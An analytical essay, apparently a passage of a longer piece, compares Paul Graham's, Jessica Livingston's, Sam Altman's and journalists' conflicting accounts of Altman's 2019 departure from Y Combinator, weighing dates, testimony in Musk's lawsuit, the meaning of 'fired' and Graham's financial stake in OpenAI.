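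The most important part of the statement is its new claim that Altman could have stayed. It implies that he left because of a rule that YC's president should have only one full-time job, rather than because of a judgment on him. The claim is compatible with what Graham told the Journal, since in both versions Livingston raised the matter and Altman agreed. But Altman never took up the option of staying, so later events can't confirm that he had it. The best evidence would be Livingston's exact words to him, which nobody has published.

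Graham gave a third account in April 2026. He told the New Yorker that YC's founders "didn't have the legal power to fire anyone" and could only apply moral pressure. After the magazine published its profile of Altman, Graham denied that the founders had removed Altman because partners distrusted him. He wrote that he kept insisting on this because it was "so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions", not to defend Altman.

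Graham probably did lack the legal power to remove Altman. Under the 2014 plan, that power belonged to the Board of Overseers, on which Livingston had a seat and Graham did not. If the board still existed in 2019, she could have asked it to act, but no account of the exit mentions that she did. Even so, Altman would have struggled to carry on as president without the support of Graham and Livingston, who had founded YC and picked him to run it.

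Graham's phrase "moral pressure" is harder to reconcile with his other statements, because people rarely need to pressure someone who agrees immediately. He may only have meant that a request from the founders carried weight. But he conceded more than he had in 2024, when he made it sound as if Livingston had raised a reasonable point about working hours and Altman had accepted it.

### The remark about lying

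Graham also disputed the New Yorker's report that he had told YC colleagues Altman "had been lying to us all the time". He remembered talking to a YC partner after Altman resigned, who said that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham replied that Altman had told YC's founders that the partners were content, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us".

In Graham's version, the possible lie concerned one subject and might have been an honest mistake, while in the magazine's version he accused Altman of lying, without qualification or limit to one subject. Someone who heard the milder remark could easily have remembered it years later as the harsher one, especially after November 2023. Graham also has reasons to prefer the milder version. There may have been two conversations, since the magazine reported that he spoke to "colleagues" and he remembered speaking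 to a single partner. Either way, Graham agrees that he raised the possibility that Altman had lied to him.

Graham then played the remark down further, writing, "Every YC president tends to tell us the partners are happy." He said Ralston had done the same and had also been wrong. Unhappy partners mean the president is doing a bad job, Graham wrote, and no one wants to admit that or even see it. He said the founders had since learned to ask the partners themselves, and that the partners were now happy.

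"Every" here covers only three people, the presidents since Graham. But if Altman and Ralston, two presidents in a row, gave the founders the same wrong report, the report alone is weak evidence that Altman was being dishonest. Graham denied that anyone had fired Altman, but he also confirmed that some partners had been unhappy under Altman.

The more serious conflict is over when Graham learned that the partners were unhappy. His account implies that he learned this only after Altman had resigned, but the New Yorker reported that partners had complained to Graham by 2018. Those complaints could have been the main reason the founders spoke to Altman, but only if the magazine is right. A dated message from a partner to Graham would settle the question, and the magazine's unspecified "contemporaneous materials" may include one.

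The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI #16* that Graham had misdescribed the New Yorker's account and that his denial "fails to contradict it". This is partly right, because the reporters mostly described what Graham had said in private, and his denial did not address the 2018 complaints or his reported statement that Altman was resisting. But the reporters also referred to Altman's "removal" in their own words, so Graham was disputing a claim they had made.

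### The order of events

Graham said in 2024 that Livingston asked Altman to choose between YC and OpenAI after OpenAI announced its subsidiary. But OpenAI announced the subsidiary on 11 March 2019, three days after YC announced Altman's exit, so Graham's order of events, taken literally, doesn't fit the dates.

Graham may have meant when he and Livingston heard about the subsidiary. They could have heard early, because Livingston was one of OpenAI's first funders and the plan was not new. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's board approved a for-profit subsidiary and a sale of equity after Musk left the board in February 2018. Lopatto and Field's (2026) live trial coverage mentioned a term sheet, an outline of an investment deal, from that year. Altman's interest in leading such a company went back further. Molo, Musk's lawyer, questioned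 him about how intent he had been in September 2017 on becoming its chief executive.

So Livingston could have known about the subsidiary, and about Altman's likely job there, well before March 2019. In that case Graham's reason could still be right and only his date wrong, which is a small mistake for someone writing five years later. An early request would also fit the New Yorker's date for the partners' complaints, and YC's statement on 8 March that Altman had already handed over his operational duties. But it would mean that Altman kept the presidency for months after agreeing to give it up, which an impatient founder might well have seen as resistance.

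If the request came only days before 8 March, that would explain why YC had no successor to name and why the chairman title was so poorly worked out. It would also have left hardly any time for Altman to resist, or for the handover that YC described as finished.

The mistake matters because Graham says the announcement prompted Livingston to speak to Altman. If she spoke to him much earlier, something else may have prompted her, and the new company may have been only one of her reasons.

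### What Livingston has said

Livingston does not appear to have described the exit publicly, although Graham says she was the person who spoke to Altman. Her part is known only from Graham and journalists.

In late 2024, Livingston and her longtime YC colleague Carolynn Levy interviewed Altman on their podcast, The Social Radars. Livingston introduced him as YC's president from 2014 to 2019 and recalled that "we asked you to take over YC". They discussed how he had recruited startups and fought with investors on founders' behalf. Levy asked for his fondest memories of the job, and Livingston then moved on to OpenAI without either of them asking why he had left YC.

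By contrast, they talked at length about Altman's firing from OpenAI in November 2023, and Livingston was on his side. When Altman said he was not proud of having demanded that the whole board resign, she told him she didn't blame him at all. He remembered that she had sent "the nicest note or tweet" at the time.

The two were evidently on good terms by then. Hagey's report that Livingston stopped speaking to Altman for years after the exit could still be true, since they could have made up by late 2023. A friendly host might also skip a painful subject, or one she thought would bore her listeners. Livingston did say that Altman had started OpenAI as "a side project". If she thought of it that way at YC, that would help explain her reported surprise at how much time he was giving it.

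Livingston also said she intends to write a book about YC. It could include her first account of the exit, which she is said to have initiated.

### Altman's account and his testimony

Altman has said much less than Graham. According to the New Yorker passage quoted in Daring Fireball, he has maintained in public and in recent depositions that YC never fired him, and he told the magazine that he did not resist leaving. His denial in the depositions deserves more weight than a remark to a reporter because he made it under oath. But it could still be true if YC's founders had asked him to resign, and he does not say in his reported answers whether they did.

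On The Social Radars, Altman described himself as "extremely not a fighter, anti-confrontation". Someone like that might agree to leave as soon as Livingston raised it, then put off the awkward parts. Altman could then sincerely believe that he had not resisted, even if Graham had sincerely complained that he was resisting. This is a guess, but it fits what a YC partner told Hagey about Altman avoiding conflict.

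Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026, and his honesty was the main subject of the cross-examination. Molo first asked whether Altman was completely trustworthy, then questioned him about a long list of people who had called him deceptive, including four former OpenAI colleagues and directors, two founders of the rival company Anthropic, and Altman's colleagues at Loopt. Lopatto and Field wrote that after more than ten minutes of this, the judge wanted to move on.

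The YC exit would have fit well on Molo's list, but it does not appear in their coverage, in Bloomberg Government's or The Mendocino Voice's, or in The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). YC came up only as a shareholder in OpenAI.

Molo may still have raised the exit. The Mendocino Voice reported that he cited accusations from companies where Altman had worked before, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* mentions older criticism from Altman's career as an executive and investor. Both descriptions could refer to Loopt or YC, and only a full transcript would show which.

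The outcome of Musk's trial against OpenAI doesn't help establish how Altman left Y Combinator either, because the case was about whether Altman and his colleagues had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Three meanings of "fired"

Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from the word "fired", which could mean any of these:

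1. Someone with the power to end Altman's job did so, whether or not he agreed.
2. People whose support he needed asked him to resign, and he did.
3. They told him he could not keep two jobs, and he chose the other one.

There is no good evidence that anyone at YC dismissed Altman in the strict sense, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. Graham and Altman both deny it, and neither the Journal nor the New Yorker reported a formal dismissal. Toner and the Post's headline both used the word "fired", but Toner was relying on press reports, and the Post's sources reportedly described a request to leave.

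The Journal reported that Altman was asked to resign. The New Yorker's conclusion that the parting was "not entirely mutual" is consistent with that, as are Graham's remarks about immediate agreement and moral pressure. Altman's denial does not rule it out. He told the magazine that he did not resist, which suggests there was something to resist, though he may simply have been answering the reporters' question. Many people would call this a firing, because organisations often let senior people resign to save face, and agreeing quickly does not change whose idea it was.

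Only Graham's 2024 statement clearly describes a choice between two jobs, and ordinary usage is less settled on whether someone who leaves after being given such a choice was fired. If a university told a professor to give up a full-time job elsewhere or leave, and he left, most people would not say that the university fired him. But if the university knew he would pick the other job, and hoped he would, it was really asking him politely to resign.

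Graham and the Journal therefore differ mainly on whether Altman could really have stayed. Graham says Altman was already going to be chief executive of the new company when Livingston spoke to him. Staying at YC would have meant handing that company to someone else just as it set out to raise billions of dollars. Graham may be sincere in saying he would have accepted this, and Livingston may still have known it would not happen.

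The Journal's reporters may have heard about the same choice and shortened it to "asked him to resign". That would have been a serious distortion, and they had Graham on the record when they wrote it. More likely, other sources told them about a plain request to resign.

### Graham's reliability

Graham has said more about the exit than anyone else involved, so his credibility matters. John Gruber questioned it in Daring Fireball in April 2026, observing that Graham kept denying that Altman was removed but never said Altman was honest or trustworthy. Gruber argued that such a statement from Graham would carry tremendous weight and that its absence was conspicuous.

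Later that month, as the trial in Musk's lawsuit against Altman began, Graham went a little further. In a post quoted by The Ringer, he wrote that Altman was not qualitatively different from other powerful people in Silicon Valley and that "I don't think he's less honest than Elon". This is faint praise, since witnesses were about to question the trustworthiness of both men. Gruber repeated his objection in May without mentioning the post.

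Graham has avoided vouching for Altman, but this matters less for the YC exit than for Altman's general reputation. Even if Graham doubted Altman's honesty, he could still have parted with him over his second job. Graham also said he was correcting a claim about his own actions, which did not require him to vouch for Altman's character. But his reticence makes it harder to accept his claim that he would have been content for Altman to stay, since he had volunteered praise before, calling Altman "fundamentally benevolent" in 2014.

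The other reason for doubt is financial, since YC owns part of OpenAI. Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through YC. The estimate of YC's stake, about 0.6 percent, rests on one unnamed source who knows several OpenAI investors (Gruber, 2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that would be worth just over $5 billion.

Gruber went too far in writing that Graham "personally has billions of dollars at stake". The shares belong to YC, and it is not publicly known how much of their value would go to Graham. He would need about 40 percent of YC's holding to have even $2 billion. But Gruber is right that journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should tell readers about the stake.

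In a 2024 reply, Graham said he had just learned of a $10 million investment. If so, the investment cannot have influenced how he treated Altman in 2019 or what he told the Journal in 2023. His basic account, that Livingston raised the matter and Altman agreed, did not change after he found out. That is mildly reassuring, although the only evidence of when he learned of the investment is his own statement.

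The $10 million is also a poor guide to what YC might gain. If that money bought the whole reported stake, the investment has grown about 500-fold. YC would have had to invest early, because $10 million buys 0.6 percent of a company only at a valuation of about $1.7 billion or less. YC may also have acquired shares in other ways.

A stake of this size gives Graham a reason to be careful about what he says about Altman. It gives him less reason to invent a story about YC, since OpenAI's value hardly depends on how Altman left YC in 2019. Graham could also have protected Altman more by denying that he had said anything like the quotation about lying, but he confirmed that he had wondered whether Altman was lying to him.
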